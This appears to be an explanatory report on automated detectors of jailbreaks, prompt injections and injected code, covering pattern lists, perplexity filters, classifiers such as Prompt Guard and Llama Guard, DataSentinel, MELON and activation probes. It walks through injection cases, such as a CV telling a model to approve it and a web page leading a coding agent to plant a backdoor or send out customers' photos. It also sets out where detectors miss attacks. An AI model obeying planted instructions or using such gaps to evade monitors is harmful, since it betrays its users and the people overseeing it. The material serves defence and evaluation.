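# Detecting adversarial inputs and injected code as a partial control on AI behaviour

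## What are adversarial inputs and injected code, and when can each be checked?

Operators of AI systems use two kinds of automated check to keep those systems from doing harm. One examines inputs, such as a user's request or a web page, for signs that someone designed them to make the system misbehave. The other examines code, whether an AI wrote it or the operators downloaded it, for harmful functions that someone has hidden in it. Each check uses a *detector*, a program that scores each item and flags it when the score passes a set level. Detectors make mistakes, so they are at best a partial control on what an AI system does.

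Most of the systems at issue are built around a *language model*, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. A chatbot produces its answers by repeating this prediction. An *AI agent* is, roughly, a language model with the means to act. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as programs that take in information from their environment and undertake "self-directed actions" towards a goal that someone else has set. Software around the model passes its output to tools, which might run a command or fetch a page, and then adds the results to the model's input. That input can therefore include text written by strangers.

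### Adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is an input designed to make an AI system behave in a way its provider or user does not want. There are three main kinds.

Perturbed images and texts are the oldest kind of adversarial input. The attacker makes a small change to an ordinary input so that the model puts it in the wrong category. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the non-profit software security project OWASP, describes a traffic sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it and an email worded so that a spam filter lets it through. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems took for speed limit signs. Such inputs are valid data and contain no commands. They often look ordinary to a person, but the model has learned category boundaries that are wrong for them.

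A *jailbreak* is an adversarial input that users write to try to get a model to break its provider's rules. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often place standing instructions before the user's input, and the jailbreaker tries to get an answer despite both. OWASP points out that the person who receives the forbidden output is normally the person who asked for it, so the attack doesn't affect the system's other users. It can still harm people outside the system, such as someone whose photograph the user has uploaded.

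In a *prompt injection*, a third-party attacker places instructions in content that the system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, and the recruiter may never notice.

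Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. OWASP and the NIST taxonomy include instructions that users type themselves, and call the third-party kind "indirect". Here the term means only the third-party kind, because it matters a good deal for detection whether the hostile text comes from the user or from a page the user has never read.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. David C accepts that the two look alike but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection. They send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation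 and only ever predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should work on limiting the damage.

### Injected code

*Injected code* is code with a hidden harmful function that someone has added to a program, package, agent skill or model file. It might copy passwords to an outside server, open a *backdoor* (a concealed way in for later use), or be a *logic bomb*, which does nothing until some condition is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" for secret interference with a system's development, such as hidden code that gives an outsider control of an AI system. An ordinary programming error can be just as damaging, but it is not injected code because nobody put it there on purpose.

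Injected code can turn up in four places, the first of which is code that an AI has written. A prompt injection can lead a coding agent to write harmful code, and so can corrupted training. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which attackers altered the training data of code-suggestion models so that the models proposed insecure code.

Third-party packages are the second place where malicious code can enter. Almost all software, including AI systems, relies on ready-made components from public collections, and one of those components could be malicious.

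*Agent skills*, a newer category, are bundles of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as converting image formats. They are hard to classify because the scripts can contain ordinary malware while the written instructions can act as a prompt injection. Scanning only the scripts would miss an injection in the instructions.

The last place is the file developers use to share a trained model. Some file formats allow code to run as the file loads, and a scanner can look for that code. The file also holds the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, and an attacker can train a backdoor into these without adding any code. Vassilev and colleagues say that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned weights need new methods. They also cite experiments in which such backdoors survived further training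 by people who had downloaded the model. A clean scan is therefore evidence about the file's code but provides very little evidence about how the model will behave.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) groups adversarial inputs with injected code. It is a preliminary draft for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states, and it builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. One NIST control requires organisations to scan outside files for malicious code as staff download, open or run them, to block or quarantine what the scan finds, and to deal with false alarms. The draft adds that adversarial content in a model's inputs "is treated as malicious code", and lists poisoned training data, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples. Prompt injections are not on that list, though the general wording seems to cover them.

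A laboratory would run its input detectors as it runs its virus scanners, with automatic updates and alerts to staff. It would keep samples of what they catch. It would also record which detector version screened which data, so that it could rescreen old data once detectors improve.

David C recommends the opposite, that designers should *not* treat prompt injection as a form of code injection. He worries that people who classify it that way will expect a complete fix. Thiergart and colleagues do not promise one, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They call robust detection of adversarial content an open research problem and judge the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft applies the routines of malware scanning to text, but does not imply that they will work as well there as they do on files.

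### Two moments for checking

A detector can work at two points. The *intent stage* is before the system acts, when only the request, the retrieved content and any stated plan can be examined. *After implementation*, code or a component exists, and someone can examine it before merging, installing, loading or running it. These are descriptive labels, not standard terms.

The term "intent stage" could mislead, because a detector at this point can only infer a purpose from text. It will give the same score to two people who type the same sentence for different reasons. An agent's stated plan is not conclusive evidence of its purpose either. OWASP warns that the reasoning a model writes out is also output, and is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the model's actions. After implementation there is something concrete to examine, though its purpose may still be unclear. For example,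 a script that sends files to another computer could be backing them up or stealing them.

Suppose that a company runs an image-editing service, and that an AI coding agent maintains the service's software. Three things happen in one week.

A user uploads a stranger's photo and asks for a sexualised edit. If the company's rules forbid such edits, this is an attempted jailbreak, whether the user asks outright or disguises the request. Only an intent-stage detector can catch it before the model acts. A code scanner can't help because the request produces a picture, not code. The company could also inspect the finished picture, but that is a separate safeguard. Even a good detector cannot determine from the words and image alone whether the person in the photo is a stranger to the user or has agreed to the edit.

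The coding agent, looking for help with a bug, opens a web page that contains hidden instructions. An intent-stage detector can examine the page's text before it reaches the model. If the detector misses the instructions and the agent writes a backdoor into the service's software, a code scanner can still catch it before anyone merges the change. But if the agent instead uses its existing access to send customers' photos to the attacker, there is no new code to scan, and so no second check.

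The agent also downloads a skill that contains malware. The main check here comes after implementation, when a scanner can examine the skill's scripts before the agent loads them. An intent-stage detector would have been right to pass the request that led to the download (such as "add support for this file format") because the request was innocent. An input detector is still somewhat useful for checking the skill's written instructions, which the model will read like any other text.

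What counts as misbehaviour here depends on the standard applied. Behaviour can break the law, break a provider's policy, or be harmful without breaking any rule. The sexualised edit may be illegal, against policy and harmful at once. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the EU AI Act a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary. A *prohibited practice* is a use or supply of AI that Article 5 of the Act bans. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which places a system on the market or puts it into service, from the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. The new ban depends on purpose and safeguards as well as consent, so one user's request is not enough to establish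 whether the company has broken it.

The company's policy can be stricter than the law. It might prohibit all nudity, including edits that adults request of their own photos. A user who gets around that rule has carried out a jailbreak but may not have done anything illegal. An edit that makes a classmate look ridiculous might be lawful and within the policy but still cause harm. A detector built to enforce the policy would be working correctly if it let that edit through.

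### Counting hits and false alarms

To turn a detector's score into a decision, someone must set a *threshold*, the score above which the detector raises a flag. In an invented example, the image service receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
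| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The *true positive rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. Most flagged items are therefore harmless, even though the detector flags 90% of malicious items and only 2% of harmless ones.

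This happens because harmless requests are so much more common. If *t* is the true positive rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of all items that are malicious, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If 10 of the 10,000 requests were malicious instead of 100, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 200 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 4%. Precision measured on a test set where half the items are malicious is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live service where hardly any are. Accuracy, the share of all items that a detector sorts correctly, is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99% on the requests in the table above.

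Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers often plot the two rates against each other across all thresholds as a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, and a single published pair of rates is one point on that curve. Which point to choose depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the image service wrongly refuses a holiday photo, it annoys a customer, who can try again. If it wrongly passes a malicious skill, an attacker may gain free access to the company's servers, so the company might reasonably accept many more false alarms from its code scanner than from its request filter.

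## How do detectors flag an adversarial input before the system acts?

An input detector scores each request or retrieved page, and the software around the model then lets the input through, blocks it or sends it to a slower check. Detectors differ mainly in the information they use. Many use only the text of the input. Others run a model on that text and check whether the model still behaves as expected. Activation probes use the model's internal activations while it processes the input.

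### Working from the text

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. A developer collects phrases that appear in known attacks, such as common ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a program flags any input that contains one. Pattern rules need no training data, and they usually need no threshold because an input either matches or doesn't. They are fast, and anyone can see why they flagged an input. But they also flag news articles that quote an attack, and they miss the same attack when it is reworded. *ControlNET* (2025), a paper on systems that retrieve documents, uses the term "rule-based guardrails" much more broadly, to include checks on outputs and on a model's internal activations.

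*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t_i$ on the basis of the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gave every token 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000.

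A perplexity filter is useful because some attackers let a program search for wording that works, and the result can be gibberish. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran such a search to train their own detector in *DataSentinel*, and the search ended on a string of nonsense fragments. The filter needs no examples of attacks, because the developer measures a sample of ordinary inputs and sets the threshold at a perplexity that only, say, 1% of them exceed.

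The filter can't catch an attack written in fluent prose. The hidden instruction in the recruiter's CV would probably be about as predictable as the rest of the CV, but a list of part numbers, or a message in a language the model has rarely seen, may well trigger the filter. A short burst of gibberish barely changes the average over a long document, so it makes sense to score short stretches separately.

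Many ready-made detectors are small classifiers. A developer makes one by taking a language model already trained on general text and *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case inputs labelled "harmless" or "malicious". Meta's Prompt Guard is a well-known example. The first version had 86 million weights and used separate labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models. Prompt Guard 2 uses only the labels "benign" and "malicious". Meta dropped the injection label because it had proved "too broad to be useful", according to the new version's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*.

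Prompt Guard 2 treats an input as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the request is harmful or the attempt is likely to succeed. So if a user of the image service openly asks for a sexualised edit, Prompt Guard 2 will probably let the request through.

Meta trained the classifier on public collections of web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks, plus injections it generated itself and attacks from *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) of earlier versions. It also changed the training objective, which now penalizes extremely confident outputs on harmless prompts as well as wrong labels. Meta wanted to stop the classifier from fitting the harmless training examples too closely and then misclassifying unfamiliar text.

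The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1. In an example from Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attempt to cancel the model's instructions scores 1.000. Real inputs fall in between, so the choice of threshold matters. Meta compared the old and new versions of the detector on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random malicious input outscores a random harmless one, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. But with each version's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old version caught 21.2% of the jailbreaks and the new one caught 97.5%. In the old version, a small fraction of harmless prompts outscored most of the attacks. For an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, the difference in attacks caught matters more than the difference in area.

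Prompt Guard 2 can process 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. This keeps a short attack from being diluted by the text around it, but each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment had a 1% chance of being flagged and the errors were independent, a harmless document of 40 segments would have a $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%, chance of being flagged. A threshold that suits chat messages may therefore be much too low for web pages.

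Once the classifier flags an input, the developer's software determines the response. It might refuse the request, remove the page from the model's input, ask a person or just log the event. Meta also recommends using the scores to identify users who attack repeatedly.

The security company Protect AI offers a similar classifier with a narrower purpose. According to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the classifier detects prompt injections in English but does not detect jailbreaks. Protect AI trained it on 22 public datasets and on injections the company wrote after studying research papers, security competitions and users' feedback. The classifier labels benign inputs 0 and injections 1. Protect AI advises against running it on a developer's standing instructions because it raises false alarms on them, perhaps because it has learned to pick out instructions.

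Protect AI tested its classifier on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data and measured a recall of 99.74%, a precision of 91.59% and an accuracy of 95.25%. These figures imply that about half the prompts were malicious and that the classifier flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. If only one input in a hundred were malicious, the same error rates would mean that about 90% of flagged inputs were harmless.

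Neither classifier can compare a request with a company's own rules. Developers can do this with a larger language model by putting the rules in its prompt, as in Meta's Llama Guard line, which began with the paper *Llama Guard* (2023). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the procedure for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights. The developer writes a prompt containing a description of the task, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and asks for a verdict on the last message only. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the codes of the categories the message violates. Meta's default list has 14 categories, including violent crimes, privacy and sexual content. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions without retraining the model.

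Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to apply categories based on a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to NVIDIA's developer page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The model answers with a word, but developers can set a threshold on the probability that the answer begins with "unsafe". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes this method for the previous version.

Llama Guard looks for content that breaks a policy, while Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override a system's instructions. The plain request for a sexualised edit falls under a Llama Guard category, but Prompt Guard 2 would pass it. The CV's instruction to approve an applicant contains nothing forbidden, so a content policy gives no reason to flag it, but it may well count as an attempt to override the recruiter's instructions. A service that faces both kinds of input needs both kinds of detector. Llama Guard 4 accepts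 pictures together with text but does not support AI-generated pictures, so the image company could use it to check the user's upload but not the finished edit.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) takes the written-policy approach further by introducing two models that write out their reasoning about a policy before they label content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a good explanation is worth a delay. A Mozilla.ai documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes a software library that reduces the result to "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Because this output is a word rather than a score, a developer makes the check stricter by rewriting the policy instead of changing a threshold.

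### Testing how a model reacts

Some detectors test whether the model follows instructions in a document, because that is what makes a prompt injection dangerous. Instructions alone don't make a document suspicious, since ordinary documents such as recipes contain them too.

DataSentinel builds on a method called *known-answer detection*. The detector tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text that follows. The key is a random string, seven characters long in the experiments. If the model's output contains the key, the detector passes the text. Otherwise, the model has presumably followed some instruction in the text, and the detector flags the text. The result is a yes or no, with no score or threshold. The model is used only for this test, so it does no harm if the text misleads it.

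A model that resists prompt injection would be a bad detector here, because it would go on repeating the key whatever the text contained. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detection model to be *more* vulnerable than usual. Let $g(x)$ be its output on the repeat-the-key job followed by the text $x$, and let $\ell(k, g(x))$ be a loss that is small when the output is the key $k$. The training adjusts the model to minimise

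$$-\operatorname{average}\,\ell\big(k, g(x_{\text{contaminated}})\big) + \beta\,\operatorname{average}\,\ell\big(k, g(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

with $\beta$ setting the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards the model for losing the key when the text contains an injection, and the second rewards it for keeping the key when the text is clean. The contaminated texts come from a simulated attacker who knows the detector. Training alternates between improving the simulated attack and improving the detector, and three rounds were enough.

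The test covered seven kinds of task, such as summarising and spam detection, and nine published attacks. DataSentinel raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts and missed at most 7% of the injections in any combination of attack and task. Known-answer detection without the fine-tuning flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of injections from the strongest type of attack. A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the main model took about 15 seconds to do its work.

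These numbers are very good, but the clean texts were mostly short ones like news sentences and text messages. The results therefore give little evidence of how often DataSentinel would flag a harmless page of installation instructions.

DataSentinel can also miss most injections when the attacker's task is of the same type as the user's and the attack has been adapted to the detector. In one such test, where both tasks were to judge the sentiment of a text, it missed 87% of them. Liu and colleagues explain that this kind of attack can work through misleading data alone, without any instruction, which makes it a perturbed input of the older kind. An applicant who raised a CV's score through odd wording, without giving the model any command, would be a similar case.

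*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injections by testing how an agent reacts when the user's request is replaced. An agent's next action normally depends on the user's request, but once a prompt injection has taken over, it depends mostly on the retrieved text. MELON therefore runs the agent twice at each step. The original run includes the user's request and everything the agent has retrieved. The masked run keeps the retrieved material but replaces the request with a neutral prompt that asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text.

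Suppose the image service's coding agent has read the page with hidden instructions and is about to send customers' photos to an outside address. In the masked run, the agent has no bug to fix and no reason to send anything, so if it makes the same call, the page is the likely cause. MELON then stops the agent before the call goes out.

Two details make the comparison work better. The masked run may reach the attacker's task earlier than the original run does, so MELON stores all its tool calls and compares each new call with the whole store. It also allows for small differences between calls. An *embedding model* turns a description of each call into a vector (a list of numbers), in such a way that similar meanings give similar vectors. For calls $c$ and $h$ with vectors $\phi(c)$ and $\phi(h)$, the score is

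$$\text{sim}(c,h) = \frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|}$$

and MELON raises a flag when any pair scores above 0.8. Nobody has to train anything, and changing the threshold to any value between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference to the results.

Zhu and colleagues tested their detector on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with 629 attack cases. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the average attack success rate fell from 16.06% to 0.24%. The agent still completed 59% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 69% without the defence. With either of two detectors that judged only the retrieved text, the agent completed about 21%, because those detectors halted it whenever they found an injection, even one the agent would have ignored.

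Without any attack, MELON cut the share of tasks completed from 80% to 68% and roughly doubled the cost of model calls. Its false positive rate was 9.28%, or nine of 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks and should not count as errors. Their argument has some merit, but the users had asked for these actions, and a person who keeps a to-do list online would call the flag a false alarm. MELON cannot distinguish such requests from attacks, because in both cases the action comes from the retrieved text.

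MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect an attack that affects only the agent's written reply, such as an attempt to talk the user into an expensive purchase. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 missed attacks and found that 73% were of this kind.

A version that averages over *n* different neutral prompts also has a mathematical guarantee. If the average similarity is $\mu_B$ for harmless actions and $\mu_V$ for hijacked ones, and the threshold $\theta$ lies between them, the rates of false alarms and misses are at most $\exp(-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2)$ and $\exp(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2)$ respectively. With 100 prompts, averages of 0.3 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, each bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. But the guarantee holds only if hijacked actions score above the threshold on average. They don't when the harm is in the reply, because there is no matching tool call, and adding prompts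 does not help. Using 100 prompts would also require 100 extra runs at every step.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are its *activations*, and they carry information about the text that the model uses to predict what comes next. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes them as its input. The simplest kind computes

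$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the vector of activations at one token, from one layer or from several joined together. The vector *w* holds one learned weight for each activation. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A learned offset *b* is then added, and the sigmoid function converts the total to a number *p* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is malicious. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but with just two activations, $h = (2, -1)$, weights $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the total is $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and *p* is about 0.82.

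To train a probe, developers run the model on harmless and malicious examples, record the activations and adjust *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels. The model itself does not change. Running the probe adds very little computation, because the model already computes *h*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-weight version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-weight version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

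The probe scores every token in a text, so the detector has to *pool* the scores into one. If 1,000 harmless tokens with a total *z* of −2 each are followed by ten malicious tokens at +6, the mean is about −1.9, which gives a *p* of 0.13 and no flag. The maximum is 6, which gives a *p* above 0.99. But the maximum also raises a false alarm if a single harmless token in a long text happens to score +6. A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the malicious passage still scores 6, while the single harmless token and its neighbours score only −1.2.

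In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The training attacks were short prompts and conversations of several turns. Gemini also accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so they also tested the probes on harmful requests placed inside huge collections of ordinary code. Probes that did reasonably well on short attacks failed almost completely on these.

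| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling means with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean failed because harmless tokens diluted the few that matter. An *attention probe* is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights must still sum to one over the whole input. In a very long input, hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with a little weight each can together outweigh the few that matter.

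One fix was to change how the probe combines the scores. *MultiMax* uses several sets of learned weights, takes the highest token score for each set and adds these up. Extra length can't dilute a maximum, so MultiMax missed almost no long attacks, but it flagged many more long harmless inputs. The rolling-means probe takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed slightly more attacks than MultiMax but raised far fewer false alarms, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. An automated search through about 2,500 designs, using Google's AlphaEvolve system, independently produced a design close to MultiMax.

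The other repair was to add long inputs to the training data of an ordinary attention probe. That also worked, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The better design got most of the benefit from training on short examples alone.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of data. A missed attack had a weight of 5. A false alarm on an ordinary request had a weight of 50, because nearly all traffic is ordinary. A false alarm on a legitimate question about cybersecurity had a weight of only 2. This low weight is as much a policy choice as a technical one, because it means security professionals will be wrongly flagged more often than other users.

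Probes also work well as the first step of a *cascade*, in which a cheap detector settles the easy cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. The team set two thresholds for the probe's score. Inputs below the lower threshold passed, inputs above the upper one were flagged, and those in between went to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a verdict. When about 8% of inputs went to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The cascade could also beat Flash at around a fiftieth of the cost.

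Google drew on these results when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The probes handled changes in input length but not every other change in the input. The rolling-means probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several conversation turns. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against adaptive attackers.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are detectors aimed mainly at the *universal jailbreak*, an especially serious kind in which a single strategy gets answers to most questions in a forbidden area. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written "constitution" that sets out which content is off limits, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The January 2026 version combines several of the methods above.

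Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Each received only its half of the conversation, and attackers found ways to make each half look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the prompt and then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. This goes beyond the intent stage because the classifier can stop an answer the model has already started.

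The exchange classifier was harder to beat but took 50% more compute to run. In the next version, a cascade, a model about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic and escalated roughly 10% of it for a closer look. Because a flag from the small model only triggered this second check, its developers could set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer main classifier and more efficient software.

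The final version replaces the small screening model with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. Training the probe is awkward because it has to score unfinished answers, but the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and labelling every token in them "harmful" would train the probe to flag harmless text.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the raw score $z = w \cdot h + b$ over the latest $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$, so that one odd token could not raise a flag:

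$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They then weighted each token's share of the training loss by

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. They set it to 1. If the smoothed scores at three points are −3, −3 and 4, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe then pays almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm. That is the right place for it, because one flag is enough to stop the answer.

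On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores, so the probe and a classifier could make up for some of each other's mistakes.

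In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the Haiku-based classifier scores the exchange as well. The final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and the system refuses if that is too high. The table gives Anthropic's comparison of the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a jailbreak that worked on more than five of eight test questions.

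| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the earlier system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

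The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a *shadow deployment* between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. The rate counts every query the system would have refused, including any real attacks, so it is not quite a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for the first Constitutional Classifiers. However, their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The final design's main gains over them were lower compute use and, apparently, greater robustness.

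To measure robustness, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards of up to $35,000 to attack the system and get it to answer eight forbidden questions. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question, based on the answer of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it succeeded on all eight questions.

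The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak by that standard. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, counted as a high-risk vulnerability, so it must have succeeded on six or seven of the eight questions. The lowest rate in the table is therefore based on one vulnerability and the exchange classifier's rate on two, so the ranking of the last three systems is rather uncertain. Participants in the bounty programme for the cascade of two classifiers had also found no universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

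## How accurate are input detectors outside the data they were trained on?

Most published accuracy figures for input detectors come from the detectors' developers, who often test on data much like their training data. In 2026, researchers who tested detectors on unfamiliar data usually found them far less accurate. The tests described here used fixed collections of attacks, so they are a poor guide to how well detectors work against adaptive attackers, who change their approach to get past a particular defence.

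### Withholding whole datasets

Researchers commonly pool examples from many sources, train a detector on most of the examples and test it on the rest, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates the results.

Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained linear activation probes on them. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 in a standard test. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained a probe on the others and tested it on the missing one. The area fell to 0.912, which means a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one about 9% of the time instead of 0.4%. For three other models, the area fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

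One possible cause is that 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. But removing the features that looked most like such shortcuts barely changed the results, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

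Detection rates also varied widely around the average from one dataset to another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of a withheld set of prompt injections placed in tool results, but only 42.8% of a withheld set of harmful requests. The same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none of those injections. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so a threshold tuned on one source could be badly wrong for another.

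Fomin also ran several released detectors without retraining them, including a classifier from the software company Deepset. Their developers may have trained them on some of the public data used in the test, so this part of the test does not strictly measure accuracy on unfamiliar data.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Prompt injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
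|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Fomin's probe, tested on withheld datasets | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |

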